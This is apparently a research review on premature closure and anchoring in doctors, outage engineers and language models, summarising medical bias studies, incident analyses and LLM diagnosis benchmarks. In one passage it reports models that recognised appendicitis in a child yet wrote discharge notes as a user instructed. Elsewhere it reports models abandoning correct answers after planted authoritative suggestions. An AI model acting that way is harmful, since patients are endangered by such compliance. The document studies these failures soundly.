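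### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Researchers also disagree about why doctors stop at the wrong diagnosis. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry attributes a considerable share of diagnostic errors to "cognitive dispositions to respond", a term meant to sound less negative than "bias". On this view, a doctor may have all the necessary knowledge and still make the wrong diagnosis by settling too quickly on a familiar pattern. The remedy would be to teach doctors to notice when they are doing this.

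Norman doubts this account and gives more weight to knowledge. Al Essa and colleagues also favour the knowledge explanation, although they have shown that distractors do harm. They cite their earlier experiments, in which biasing information had no effect on doctors who knew enough about the diseases involved, especially the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

Bayes' rule shows why such knowledge matters. A student who does not know that spider-shaped blood vessels are much more common in cirrhosis than in recurrent prostate cancer would assign that finding a likelihood ratio near 1 and have no reason to change diagnosis. This would look like anchoring or failure to update, but the student would be reasoning correctly from incomplete knowledge. The students in the experiment did lack knowledge, since their average accuracy score was only 0.27 even without a distractor.

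Graber and colleagues' finding that faulty knowledge was uncommon is evidence against this, as are the Australian simulations, where interviews showed that every doctor knew how the conditions present, although many had gaps in their knowledge of treatment. But a doctor may know how a condition presents without knowing what separates it from a similar one. A reviewer working from records can easily miss that gap, because the notes show which diagnosis the doctor pursued but not how the doctor would have interpreted a finding nobody mentioned.

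Doctors' explanations for their errors seem to depend on experience. In the Japanese survey, those describing errors from their first two years of practice were much less likely to blame cognitive bias, and residents named lack of knowledge and experience as the main factor. In the *Morbidity and Mortality Conference* programme, 11 of the 24 trainees said gaps in their knowledge had contributed. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* suggests the two explanations can overlap, since weak diagnostic skills, such as difficulty interpreting scans, may lead to premature closure.

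The experiments that Al Essa and colleagues cite are strong evidence that knowledge protects doctors from distractors, at least in written cases. They do not show that doctors in a crowded emergency department always use what they know. To settle that question, researchers would have to test separately whether doctors know the distinguishing finding and whether they act on it under pressure.

### Attempts to prevent these errors

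If biased thinking causes diagnostic errors, doctors should benefit from learning about biases, using checklists or reconsidering their first diagnosis. They should benefit more from learning what distinguishes similar diseases if the cause is missing knowledge.

There is better evidence that bias training helps doctors recognize biases than that it makes their diagnoses more accurate. All 24 trainees in the conference programme identified biases in their own cases and in their colleagues' cases, naming 27 different biases and errors in all. But recognition is a poor measure of the training's success, given Zwaan and colleagues' results. Norman concludes that there is little evidence that teaching doctors to recognize specific biases reduces diagnostic errors.

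*Best practice to identify and prevent cognitive bias in clinical decision-making* (Garrubba, Joseph and Melder, 2019) also found limited evidence on how best to manage cognitive bias. Proposals for reducing it are easier to find. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) reviewed 16 articles on critical care, 11 of which suggested ways to reduce bias, including feedback on how patients fared, changes in organizational culture, and training.

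Experience may not solve the problem either. Prakash and colleagues followed their doctors through a year of clinical work and simulations that included training in teamwork and leadership. Teamwork improved significantly, but the researchers describe the results for bias as no change. The odds ratio over the year was 0.75 for premature closure (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.08) and 0.84 for anchoring (0.66 to 1.07). Estimates below 1 suggest that the biases became less common, but both intervals include 1. With only 25 doctors, the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement, and the training was not designed to reduce bias.

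Checklists and structured reflection, in which doctors list the findings for and against each diagnosis, depend partly on knowledge. A checklist can remind a doctor to consider cirrhosis, and an instruction to reconsider can prompt a second look at the case, but neither will help a doctor who doesn't know which findings suggest cirrhosis. An instruction to reconsider could also lead a doctor to abandon a correct first diagnosis, so trials of these methods need to count correct diagnoses abandoned as well as wrong ones corrected.

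### Treating too much and too little

The clinical counterpart of over-escalation is commission bias, a tendency to act when it would be better not to. Prakash and colleagues include unnecessary treatment and departures from protocol in their definition, and name overconfidence, desperation and pressure from others as possible causes. They used a questionnaire to ask about treatments that emergency procedures did not support, including a "try anything" response. They found no sign that commission bias declined over the year (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.33).

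Premature treatment can also make the diagnosis harder. Mull and colleagues reviewed a case that ended badly and listed early empiric treatment, which doctors begin before they have established the cause, among the factors that raise the risk of diagnostic error. As with a restart, any improvement may then seem to confirm whichever disease the doctor had in mind.

Doctors can also do harm by waiting. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by not acting. It was among the most frequently identified biases in Awanzo and Thompson's review, while commission bias was not. In one case, doctors treating a 15-year-old gave more weight to the risk of bleeding from a blood-thinning drug than to the risk that a clot would spread. Training that only discourages unnecessary treatment could make this mistake more common.

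Researchers know less about treatment errors than about diagnostic errors, according to *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis*. The medical literature is therefore a better guide to how people reach a wrong diagnosis than to how often they act too drastically on a poorly supported one.

### Engineers during outages

The engineers who keep online services running have received much less attention. The most detailed study of a single outage is Allspaw's (2015) master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, about a failure at the online marketplace Etsy. Allspaw reconstructed what eight engineers thought and did, using chat transcripts, records of the graphs they viewed, the times of code changes, and interviews.

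*Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a blog summary of the thesis, gives the timeline. Shortly after 1 pm on December 4, 2014, during the holiday shopping season, Etsy's homepage stopped showing personalized items and fell back to a generic list. By 1:18, the engineers had noticed that a request for homepage sidebar data had become very slow. A minute later, before they knew why, they were discussing whether to turn the sidebar off.

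At 1:24 they suspected a part of the sidebar that featured a particular shop. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to requests for one shop, which had closed, so the theory still looked good. Four minutes later they found that the link to the shop came from a post on Etsy's blog. They dropped the first theory, turned to the part of the sidebar that displayed blog posts, and unpublished the post. Between 2:00 and 2:15 they restored the sidebar without the blog section. The site did not cache the error for the closed shop, so it repeated the slow request every time the page loaded.

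The engineers discussed five hypotheses and looked for evidence to confirm or refute each one. They also used rules of thumb, first looking for a recent change to the software and widening the search if they found none. When choosing where to look, they favoured explanations that came easily to mind because the symptoms resembled a recent failure or a memorably difficult one. This last habit was part of a successful investigation, though a psychologist might call it availability bias.

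In *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) studied 30 incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports. New code or settings had triggered ten of them. Checking recent changes first is therefore reasonable, although most of the incidents had another trigger, such as growth beyond what the system could handle.

In one of the incidents, a web application stopped working after a failed installation. The engineers correctly assumed that the installation was to blame and went back to the previous version without investigating further. In another, engineers investigated guesses about network addresses and suspicious traffic before finding that old copies of the application had filled the disk. Reviewers who looked only at incidents with a wrong diagnosis would miss the first case, where stopping early did no harm.

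Sruthi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity*, examined 93 developers' accounts of failures in live systems and divided them into 1,740 steps. In 80.4% of cases, developers formed several hypotheses by listing the immediate causes of a problem or questioning their own understanding of the system. The accounts included 159 steps that ruled out a hypothesis and 132 that supported one, so these developers were not just looking for confirmation. But the sample probably makes developers look more disciplined than they are, because people who publish such accounts have usually solved the problem and the researchers excluded accounts without clear hypotheses.

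The developers often changed a system to learn about it, a method that Google also recommends when the change is controlled. They were clearly unsure of their hypothesis in 51.5% of these interventions, and in 82% of restarts. In one case, developers restarted a storage service to find out whether it was causing a delay, and ruled it out when the delay continued. A restart can distinguish between hypotheses if the developer has decided beforehand what each result would mean.

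Sruthi and colleagues found that 2.6% of the interventions had negative consequences. In one case, a developer thought a program was slow because it kept waiting for a lock, a mechanism that stops two tasks from using the same data at once. The program was actually slow because it kept searching for suitable machines when there were too few. Removing the lock let it search faster, which overloaded the server. Sruthi and colleagues recommend asking, before any intervention, what effect the intervention would have if a rival hypothesis were true.

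Hochstein (2026), who responds to outages, writes in *Dear researchers* that engineers undo recent changes during outages on much weaker evidence than they would accept in ordinary debugging. Hochstein describes an April 2026 outage at the social network Bluesky, in which one engineer saw signs of lost network traffic and wrongly announced that an outside provider was responsible. The root cause was a new internal service that opened thousands of connections at once until the system ran out of ports, the numbered endpoints that connections use. Before finding the cause, the engineers restored service by spreading connections over many local addresses, a fix they later removed.

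Engineers can also make the opposite mistake to premature closure. An earlier part of the blog summary, *Trade-offs under pressure*, describes "thematic vagabonding", or jumping between explanations without investigating any of them properly. A team that tries too hard to avoid fixation may do this.

In *Approaching Overload*, Grayson (2019) used the chat logs of four software incidents to chart each hypothesis against the warning signs that preceded it and the actions that followed. On such a chart, fixation would appear as one hypothesis that continues despite contrary signals, and vagabonding as many short-lived hypotheses. Chat logs omit whatever the engineers thought but did not write down.

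### What applies to software agents

Anyone who reads an agent's trajectory already knowing the root cause has the same hindsight problem as the physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' study. Reviewers should therefore judge the investigation before learning the outcome, or decide in advance which queries would have distinguished between the likely causes. They should also examine successful investigations for comparison.

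The dispute over whether diagnostic errors come from bias or missing knowledge also applies to agents, and it may be easier to settle for them. A researcher can ask the same model, in a separate session, what a log message implies about two possible faults. If the model answers correctly but ignored that message during the investigation, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation. If it answers wrongly, telling the agent to reconsider may achieve little.

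Al Essa and colleagues could not show a student two versions of the same case, one with an early distractor and one with a late distractor, because the student would remember the case. A model without memory between sessions can diagnose both versions many times, so their design is easy to reuse with agents. Reading time has no clear equivalent in a model, but researchers can count the queries an agent runs after it first names a cause. This count is closer to the meaning of premature closure than reading time is, because the agent, unlike the students, can decide to stop.

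The percentages in these studies depend on the cases, the raters and the doctors' training, so they don't predict how often a language model will stop too soon. Many of the suspected causes are also specific to people, such as working at night, handling several patients at once, and worrying about blame and legal consequences. An agent could make the same mistakes for entirely different reasons, so a remedy for tired or anxious doctors might not help it.

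Another difference is that engineers can often reverse a software release, whereas doctors can rarely undo a treatment completely. An agent may therefore be right to act on evidence that would be too weak in medicine. But the Etsy engineers normally sought agreement from colleagues before changing the live site, and they trusted a colleague's review of new code more than automated tests. An agent that makes changes autonomously has no such check unless its designers provide one.

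## Controlled experiments with language models

To find out what makes a model settle on a diagnosis too early, researchers change one feature of a case and keep the rest the same. They have mostly used medical questions, thousands of which have agreed answers. The models tested read and reply to text, and most have no tools. They are not diagnostic agents, though diagnostic agents run on the same kind of model.

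### Questions without a right answer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether five models would abstain when a question had no correct option. The questions came from MedQA (500), a set based on US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA (490), which draws on African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set and shuffled the altered questions among the intact ones. They told the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate.

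The models chose a wrong option on 55 to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53 to 82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions. Handler and colleagues call this "false action" and count it as premature closure. They then used a safety prompt to tell the models to abstain unless they were highly confident, adding that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". The average false-action rate fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy than those four on the intact ones.

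The researchers also used open-ended questions. They took 861 from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring rules written by physicians, and 191 from a harder companion set in which physicians had tried to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model closed prematurely by the researchers' criteria, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt.

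| Model | Adversarial questions | HealthBench | AfriMed-QA, no right option | MedQA, no right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59 → 51 | 25 → 19 | 82 → 66 | 81 → 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 → 54 | 21 → 16 | 68 → 47 | 64 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 → 62 | 34 → 28 | 53 → 45 | 55 → 48 |
| Grok 3 | 90 → 76 | 24 → 16 | 73 → 34 | 75 → 29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91 → 82 | 45 → 38 | 74 → 48 | 78 → 53 |

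With the ordinary prompt, the models gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of the HealthBench questions and 78% of the adversarial ones. The HealthBench rate differed greatly between two kinds of question. When a question lacked important details but showed no obvious danger, the models answered without asking for more in 73 to 96% of cases. When the missing details concerned something potentially urgent, they failed to recommend urgent care or show suitable caution in 5 to 36% of cases. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a sensible doctor would also be more careful when a mistake could do more harm.

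Language models scored these open-ended answers. The main results use the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models tested and had the lowest HealthBench rate. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with GPT-5.4 fairly well (0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it was also one of the five.

### Choosing an option and closing a diagnosis

Deleting the right option from these exams removes no facts about the patient, and a model that then picks one of the remaining options accepts a diagnosis that the evidence does not support. This is not quite the same as closing a diagnosis early, because the model cannot order a test or ask a question and so has no search to end.

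The models may also have treated the task as an exam, where a guess often does no harm. The ordinary prompt mentioned no penalty for a wrong answer, and if a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, guessing is the right decision even when the probability of being correct is 0.3. When the safety prompt called abstention safer, the rate of choosing a wrong option fell by about a third, but it was still almost half. Exam habits may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

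The altered questions resemble one situation in live diagnosis. An engineer may give an agent a list of four usual causes when the real cause is a fifth, as in Google's App Engine case. An agent that always chooses from the list will be wrong no matter how much telemetry it reads.

The open-ended tests are closer to real consultations, but their criteria for premature closure are broad. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors without context. Grok 3 listed many possible causes, gave some interim advice and recommended seeing a doctor. Handler and colleagues present this as premature closure because the model should have put medical evaluation first. Yet listing many possible causes is the opposite of settling on one too early.

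In an adversarial example, a five-year-old had clear signs of appendicitis, and the user told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Some models named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis and wrote the notes anyway. These models failed dangerously by following a bad instruction, not by settling on a diagnosis too soon.

The tests in the table seem to measure several different weaknesses, and none of the percentages is a general rate of premature closure. If a single tendency to close early explained all four columns, the same models should do badly in each, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate on both sets of exam questions and the lowest on the adversarial questions.

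Multiple-choice options also make diagnosis easier by listing the correct answer. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases with and without answer options. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. Doctors who make diagnostic errors have often never considered the correct diagnosis, and a multiple-choice exam largely prevents that mistake. An agent investigating a failing system has to think of the cause without such a list.

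### Cases that arrive one piece at a time

MINT, a benchmark that many of the same researchers built, tests early commitment more directly. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*) used a language model to split each of the 1,035 cases into short pieces, about nine on average, such as the patient's age, main complaint, physical examination or laboratory results. To check that the splitting had lost nothing important, they rejoined the pieces and confirmed that accuracy barely changed.

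They then gave 11 models the pieces one at a time, in two versions of the test. In the question-first version, the model saw the question and its answer options at the start. After each piece it could wait, answer or change an earlier answer, and they told it to wait if the information was insufficient. In the question-last version, the model saw the same pieces in the same order but learned the question only at the end.

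Many models answered early in the conversation. In an analysis that plots GPT-5-mini's answers in conversations of 4 to 16 turns, over 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, and 18.5% of these early answers were wrong. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered 99.9% of cases after receiving only the question and options, with no information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

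Deferring the question raised accuracy by an average of 20.1 points, and by as much as 62.6 points, over the models' first answers in the question-first version. Some improvement would be expected even if answering early did no lasting damage, because a first answer uses only part of the evidence and a deferred answer uses all of it.

Comparing the final answers in the two versions is fairer, since the model has read the whole case in both. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models on the 600 MedQA cases.

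| Model | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | Whole case at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| o4-mini | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| Med42-70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.8 | 32.4 | 57.0 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 53.3 |

The question-first percentages exclude cases the model never answered, which made up 22% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27% for Qwen2.5-3B. Only about 1% were excluded for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, so their results are easier to interpret. GPT-5-mini's first answers were much less accurate than its final ones, but its final answers were as accurate as when it could not answer early.

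### Why the revisions count against simple anchoring

The commercial models mostly changed their first answer as contrary evidence arrived, whereas strong anchoring would have led them to keep it. Fang and colleagues report that changes from a wrong answer to a right one outnumbered changes from right to wrong by up to 10.6 times, though the ratio was higher in some of the five sets of cases. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini went from wrong to right in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%.

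The ratio alone does not rule out anchoring, because later evidence usually favours the correct diagnosis, and even a model that tends to keep its first answer should improve more often than it gets worse. GPT-5-mini's corrections are stronger evidence against anchoring. Its first answer was wrong in 23.5% of the MedQA cases, and it corrected about 85% of those errors. Its final accuracy was within one point of its accuracy when given the whole case at once, so anchoring could have had only a very small effect.

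Some smaller models behaved differently. MedGemma-1.5-4B began with a wrong answer in 68% of the MedQA cases and corrected only about 3% of those errors, although it answered 68% of the cases correctly when it was given all the information at once. This is consistent with anchoring or a failure to update. Qwen2.5-3B did not show this pattern. It changed its answers often, and more often from right to wrong (16.0%) than from wrong to right (9.6%).

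For the stronger models, then, the greater danger is stopping too soon. In MINT, the next piece of evidence arrived whether or not the model had already answered, and the instructions explicitly allowed it to revise its answer. An agent on a live system often stops querying once it names a cause, so it may never see the evidence that would have led it to correct its diagnosis.

### Early laboratory results

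Fang and colleagues also varied when laboratory results appeared in MedQA cases, placing them at turn 2, 5 or 10 of a ten-turn conversation. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately in 75.0% of cases. This fell to 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. The effect of early results was stronger for diseases whose diagnosis depends on laboratory tests (88.0%) than for others (45.5%).

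Part of the difference arises because GPT-5-mini often answered by the third or fourth turn anyway, so few cases were left by turn 10 in which it could give a first answer. The percentages seem to come from only 36 cases, since each matches a whole number of cases out of 36, 25 or 11.

Early laboratory results made GPT-5-mini answer sooner but not less accurately. Across all 249 cases with laboratory results, its first answer was correct 76.8% of the time when the results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came late. Three other models also showed no consistent harm from early results. According to the paper's abstract, saving such evidence for later prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That number matches the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's question-last and question-first accuracy with late results (92.4% and 69.1%), so it appears to measure the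 effect of deferring the question rather than moving the results.

A laboratory result can be strong evidence, so answering soon after seeing it may be sensible. To show that striking evidence causes premature closure, an experiment would need to include striking but misleading results, like the distractors that Al Essa and colleagues gave medical students.

### Suggestions that point to a wrong answer

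In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) reported the first large experiment to plant wrong suggestions in medical questions. They added one simple, misleading sentence to each of 1,273 MedQA questions and called the result BiasMedQA. They wrote seven versions of the sentence, each meant to imitate a different bias, and tested six models of the time, including GPT-4.

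The most harmful sentence, which lowered accuracy by 24.9% on average, stated that the model believed most of its colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. The least harmful began "You were previously confident that the correct answer is", followed by a wrong option, and lowered accuracy by 8.1%. Its effect on GPT-4 was only 0.2%. Schmidgall and colleagues label this sentence "confirmation bias", but the models chose no queries, so it cannot measure whether they seek confirming evidence. It is closer to a test of anchoring on one's own earlier opinion, and it reduced the models' accuracy less than the supposed opinions of others did.

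Such sentences still lower the accuracy of some newer models. *HALF* (2025) reused BiasMedQA and found that o4-mini's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on average, from 92.5%. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by 25 points when the sentence described the wrong answer as the most frequent diagnosis, and by 20 when it appealed to colleagues' opinions.

A bare assertion can sway a language model more than an argument can. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested three models on 8,627 questions, adding either an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a plain statement that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% after the plain statement. The corresponding rates were 43% and 62% for the second model and 63% and 73% for the third.

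The source of the assertion made a large difference. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option rose by 71 points when the assertion came from an authority, by 53 when it had no particular source, and by only 4 when it came from the patient.

Fang and colleagues found a similar effect in the ROUNDS experiments, where the suggestion came after the model had read the whole case and given a diagnosis. The researchers attributed the same wrong diagnosis either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training, and asked the model to reconsider. After the clinicians' advice, accuracy fell in all seven models, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. When GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one after this advice, it chose the suggested one 88% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, the gap between the two sources was about 14 points in the main experiment but only 7 when the researchers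 kept all the other wording the same, so the source explains perhaps half of the original gap.

### Deference or anchoring

These experiments show that models often follow suggestions, but this is not always anchoring, which concerns early information. In ROUNDS, the suggestion came after all the evidence, and models gave up their own earlier diagnoses to accept it.

Accepting advice can also be rational. Suppose a model assigns diagnosis A three times the probability of diagnosis B, and an experienced doctor then diagnoses B. If such doctors diagnose B in 80% of cases where B is true and 10% of cases where A is true, the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds become 8 to 3 in favour of B, and the model should change its answer. The planted suggestions were always wrong, so even a model that weighted a doctor's opinion correctly would have lost accuracy. Linzmayer and Elhadad also tried correct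 suggestions, and all three models then chose the correct option more than 88% of the time.

A fairer test is to offer the model both right and wrong suggestions and see whether it can tell them apart. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models this way on three sets of medical questions. The model first had to choose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it correctly chose "none of the above", the researchers offered either the right answer or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 accepted 89 to 93% of the right answers and 4 to 21% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 91 to 94% of the right answers but 15 to 53% of the wrong ones. Three Qwen 3 models accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, about half the time, which the researchers call "blind switching".

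In another test, the model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer, and was then shown the other wrong answers one by one. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 kept the right answer throughout in 89.8% of cases, almost the same as its 90.5% when it saw all the options together. The larger Qwen 3 model fell from 70.2% to 5.9%. Guessing at random between two answers four times would give 6.25%, so this model may not have been weighing the alternatives at all.

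The stronger models in MINT changed their answers when they received new evidence, and many of the models Guo and colleagues tested did so even without new evidence. These models showed little attachment to their first answers. This suggests that an agent on a live system may be more easily misled by an engineer's guess in the incident report than by its own first idea, though neither experiment tested this.

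*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) comes closest to imitating a misleading opening. One language model played a patient who believed in a wrong diagnosis and stressed the symptoms that fitted it, without leaving out the others. Six older models questioned this patient for three rounds and then chose a diagnosis. Accuracy was 7 points lower than with a neutral patient for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 points lower for GPT-4o and 39 points lower for GPT-3.5.

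Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. With three wrong options per question, random errors would match it about a third of the time, so the fall in accuracy is stronger evidence. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, by contrast, patients' assertions did not sway GPT-5.4. Newer models may be more resistant, or a slanted account of the symptoms may be harder to discount than a single sentence.

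*Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) reports a test in which several models worked together on each case. Their accuracy was 50% both with and without a planted suggestion designed to cause anchoring. The test used only 50 cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Models searching for a hidden rule

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided what evidence the model would see, but testing for confirmation-seeking requires letting the model choose its own evidence. Two groups have adapted Wason's number task to do this.

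Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave 11 models three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. In each round, the model guessed the rule, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 rounds. The researchers counted how many of the model's tests fitted its current guess and how many did not.

Qwen3-8B found the rule in 6% of games, the lowest rate of any model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 73%, the highest. Every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that didn't. About 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests fitted its guess, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, which found the rule in 11% of games. In Wason's original experiment, the students who got the rule right the first time ran almost twice as many tests that didn't fit their guess as tests that did.

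*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the original task's numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about that task. A model might be given the names of a bat, a bird and a small primate, and have to work out that the hidden category is "animal". It could propose three more items per turn, for up to 20 turns, and had to state the hypothesis it was testing.

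The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75 of 100 games. Three of the stronger reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, chose items that fitted their hypothesis in 24 to 39% of tests. Models without this extended reasoning did so in 66 to 82% of tests, and the best model in that group solved 41% of games. Across all 12 models, those that ran more of these confirming tests succeeded less often (correlation −0.78). Two small reasoning models solved only 12% and 21% of games, so extended reasoning was not enough by itself.

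Klayman and Ha's argument that positive tests are often sensible applies here too, so Bertolazzi and colleagues checked how each hypothesis related to the hidden category. For almost all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half the turns (for example, "vertebrate" when the category was "animal"), so only items outside the hypothesis could expose the mistake. The researchers chose the categories to produce this situation, so the results show whether models can recognize when positive tests are useless, but not how often such tests would mislead them in ordinary diagnosis.

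The link between disconfirming tests and success may not be causal, because Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models that differ in many other ways. Jhaveri and colleagues made a better comparison by switching extended reasoning on and off in the same model. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though the share of its tests that fitted its guess also rose, from about 67% to 88%. Two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses or drawing more from each result.

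Choosing the right hypotheses mattered in the word games as well, because a model can run excellent tests and still fail if it never considers the right explanation. In failed games, models proposed more hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the hidden category. When GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it had almost always tried at least one rule about the spelling of the words, such as their first letter.

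### Investigations without consequences

A test in the word or number game takes one turn, does no harm and returns a clear answer. A query to a live system may be slow or return an ambiguous answer, and the model has to choose from thousands of possible queries. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) comes closer to these conditions by having models question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. The models were 13 to 39 points less accurate than when they received the same case as a complete record.

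Asking more questions did not reliably improve diagnosis. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, collected 37% of the available information items and diagnosed 36% of cases correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 collected under 12% and also reached 36%, while the most accurate model, Kimi-K2.5, collected 14% and reached 42%. HuatuoGPT also ended its questioning early in 96% of cases. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of premature closure unless researchers also know which queries would have distinguished between the likely diagnoses.

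In longer clinical tasks, some models did hold on to a diagnosis. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), one model blamed an infection through all three rounds of a case and never identified the patient's relapsed blood disorder. Human evaluators also described a model that kept its diagnosis after new pathology results arrived. The paper gives only five such excerpts, from three models, so they show that anchoring can happen but not how often.

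None of these experiments let a model change the case it was diagnosing. A wrong answer at turn 2 did not make the patient sicker or alter the laboratory results at turn 5. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about over-escalation. They may also make early mistakes look easier to correct than they would be on a live system, where an agent that restarts a server after its first guess may erase the evidence it needed to correct that guess.

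## Agents diagnosing recorded incidents

Researchers often study agents that choose their own queries by giving them recorded telemetry from a past failure. In most of these studies, the researchers caused the failure by deliberately breaking part of a test system, so they know the root cause. The agent can search the recording but cannot change the system that produced it.

### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

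For *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) collected 48,000 runs in which open language models diagnosed recorded faults. Many earlier agents also had to find anomalies in raw telemetry and write code to do so. Riddell (2026) argues in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a thesis on the same experiments, that these extra tasks make it hard to tell whether a wrong diagnosis came from bad reasoning. The researchers therefore prepared the data themselves, using conventional software to turn logs, metrics and traces into a list of alerts and drawing up a map of which services call one another and which machines they run on.

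The 300 faults came from two test systems, MicroSS and an online shop called Online Boutique. Six models, ranging from 3 to 104 billion parameters, worked in up to three ways. In a single pass, the model read all the alerts and the whole map, then answered. In a ReAct loop, it alternated between reasoning and using tools. In the plan-first version, it wrote a plan, then revised it while carrying out the steps. The tools let an agent look up a component's alerts and explore the map. Every run had to end with three ranked hypotheses.

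The table gives the percentage of MicroSS runs in which the top hypothesis named both the right component and the right type of fault.

| Model | Single pass | ReAct loop | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 31 | 29 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 25 | 27 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 26 | could not use tools | could not use tools |
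| Command R+ (104 billion) | 21 | 19 | 14 |

Online Boutique has more components and more types of fault, and no model got more than 4% of its cases right by this measure.

To find out how the reasoning went wrong, the researchers read 30 outputs and drafted a list of failures, then refined it over seven rounds, reading 20 more outputs in each. The list has 16 kinds of failure, such as inventing evidence, blaming the component that only shows the symptom, and repeating steps without making progress. GPT-5, which was not one of the models under test, then labelled 3,073 trajectories. Two of the researchers also applied the list to 30 of these trajectories, and the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is far above the near-chance agreement of the physicians in Zwaan and colleagues' study, but a single figure for all 16 labels does not show how reliable the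 anchoring label is.

The definition of anchoring is "Fixates prematurely on one hypothesis and neglects exploration of alternatives". This definition also covers premature closure, because an agent can neglect alternatives without giving too much weight to an early clue. Failure to update has a separate label.

Llama 3.2 and Command R+ showed more anchoring, self-contradiction and faulty logic than the other models, especially in multi-step investigations. The Qwen models showed less. Llama 3.2 was the smallest model and Command R+ the largest, so size alone does not explain the difference.

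### Does anchoring cause wrong answers?

Riddell and colleagues used risk difference and relative risk to compare runs that had a given failure with runs that did not. For example, if 20% of runs with anchoring are correct and 40% of runs without it are correct, the risk difference is 20 minus 40, or −20 percentage points. The relative risk is 20 divided by 40, or 0.5, so anchored runs are half as likely to be correct.

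Anchoring, stalling, arbitrary selection of evidence and failure to update had the clearest links to wrong answers. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 points in correctness and a relative risk below 0.55, whether the researchers scored the component, the type of fault or both together.

Such a link can appear even if anchoring does no harm. Suppose agents diagnose 1,000 faults in an easy system, where they get 30% right, and 1,000 in a hard system, where they get 3% right. These rates are close to those of the better models on MicroSS and Online Boutique. Suppose the agents anchor in 200 of the easy runs and 800 of the hard ones, and that anchoring doesn't affect accuracy. The anchored runs then include 60 correct diagnoses from the easy system and 24 from the hard one, so 8.4% are correct. The other runs include 240 and 6, so 24.6% are correct. The risk difference is −16 points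 and the relative risk is 0.34, only because hard faults lead to both more anchoring and more wrong answers.

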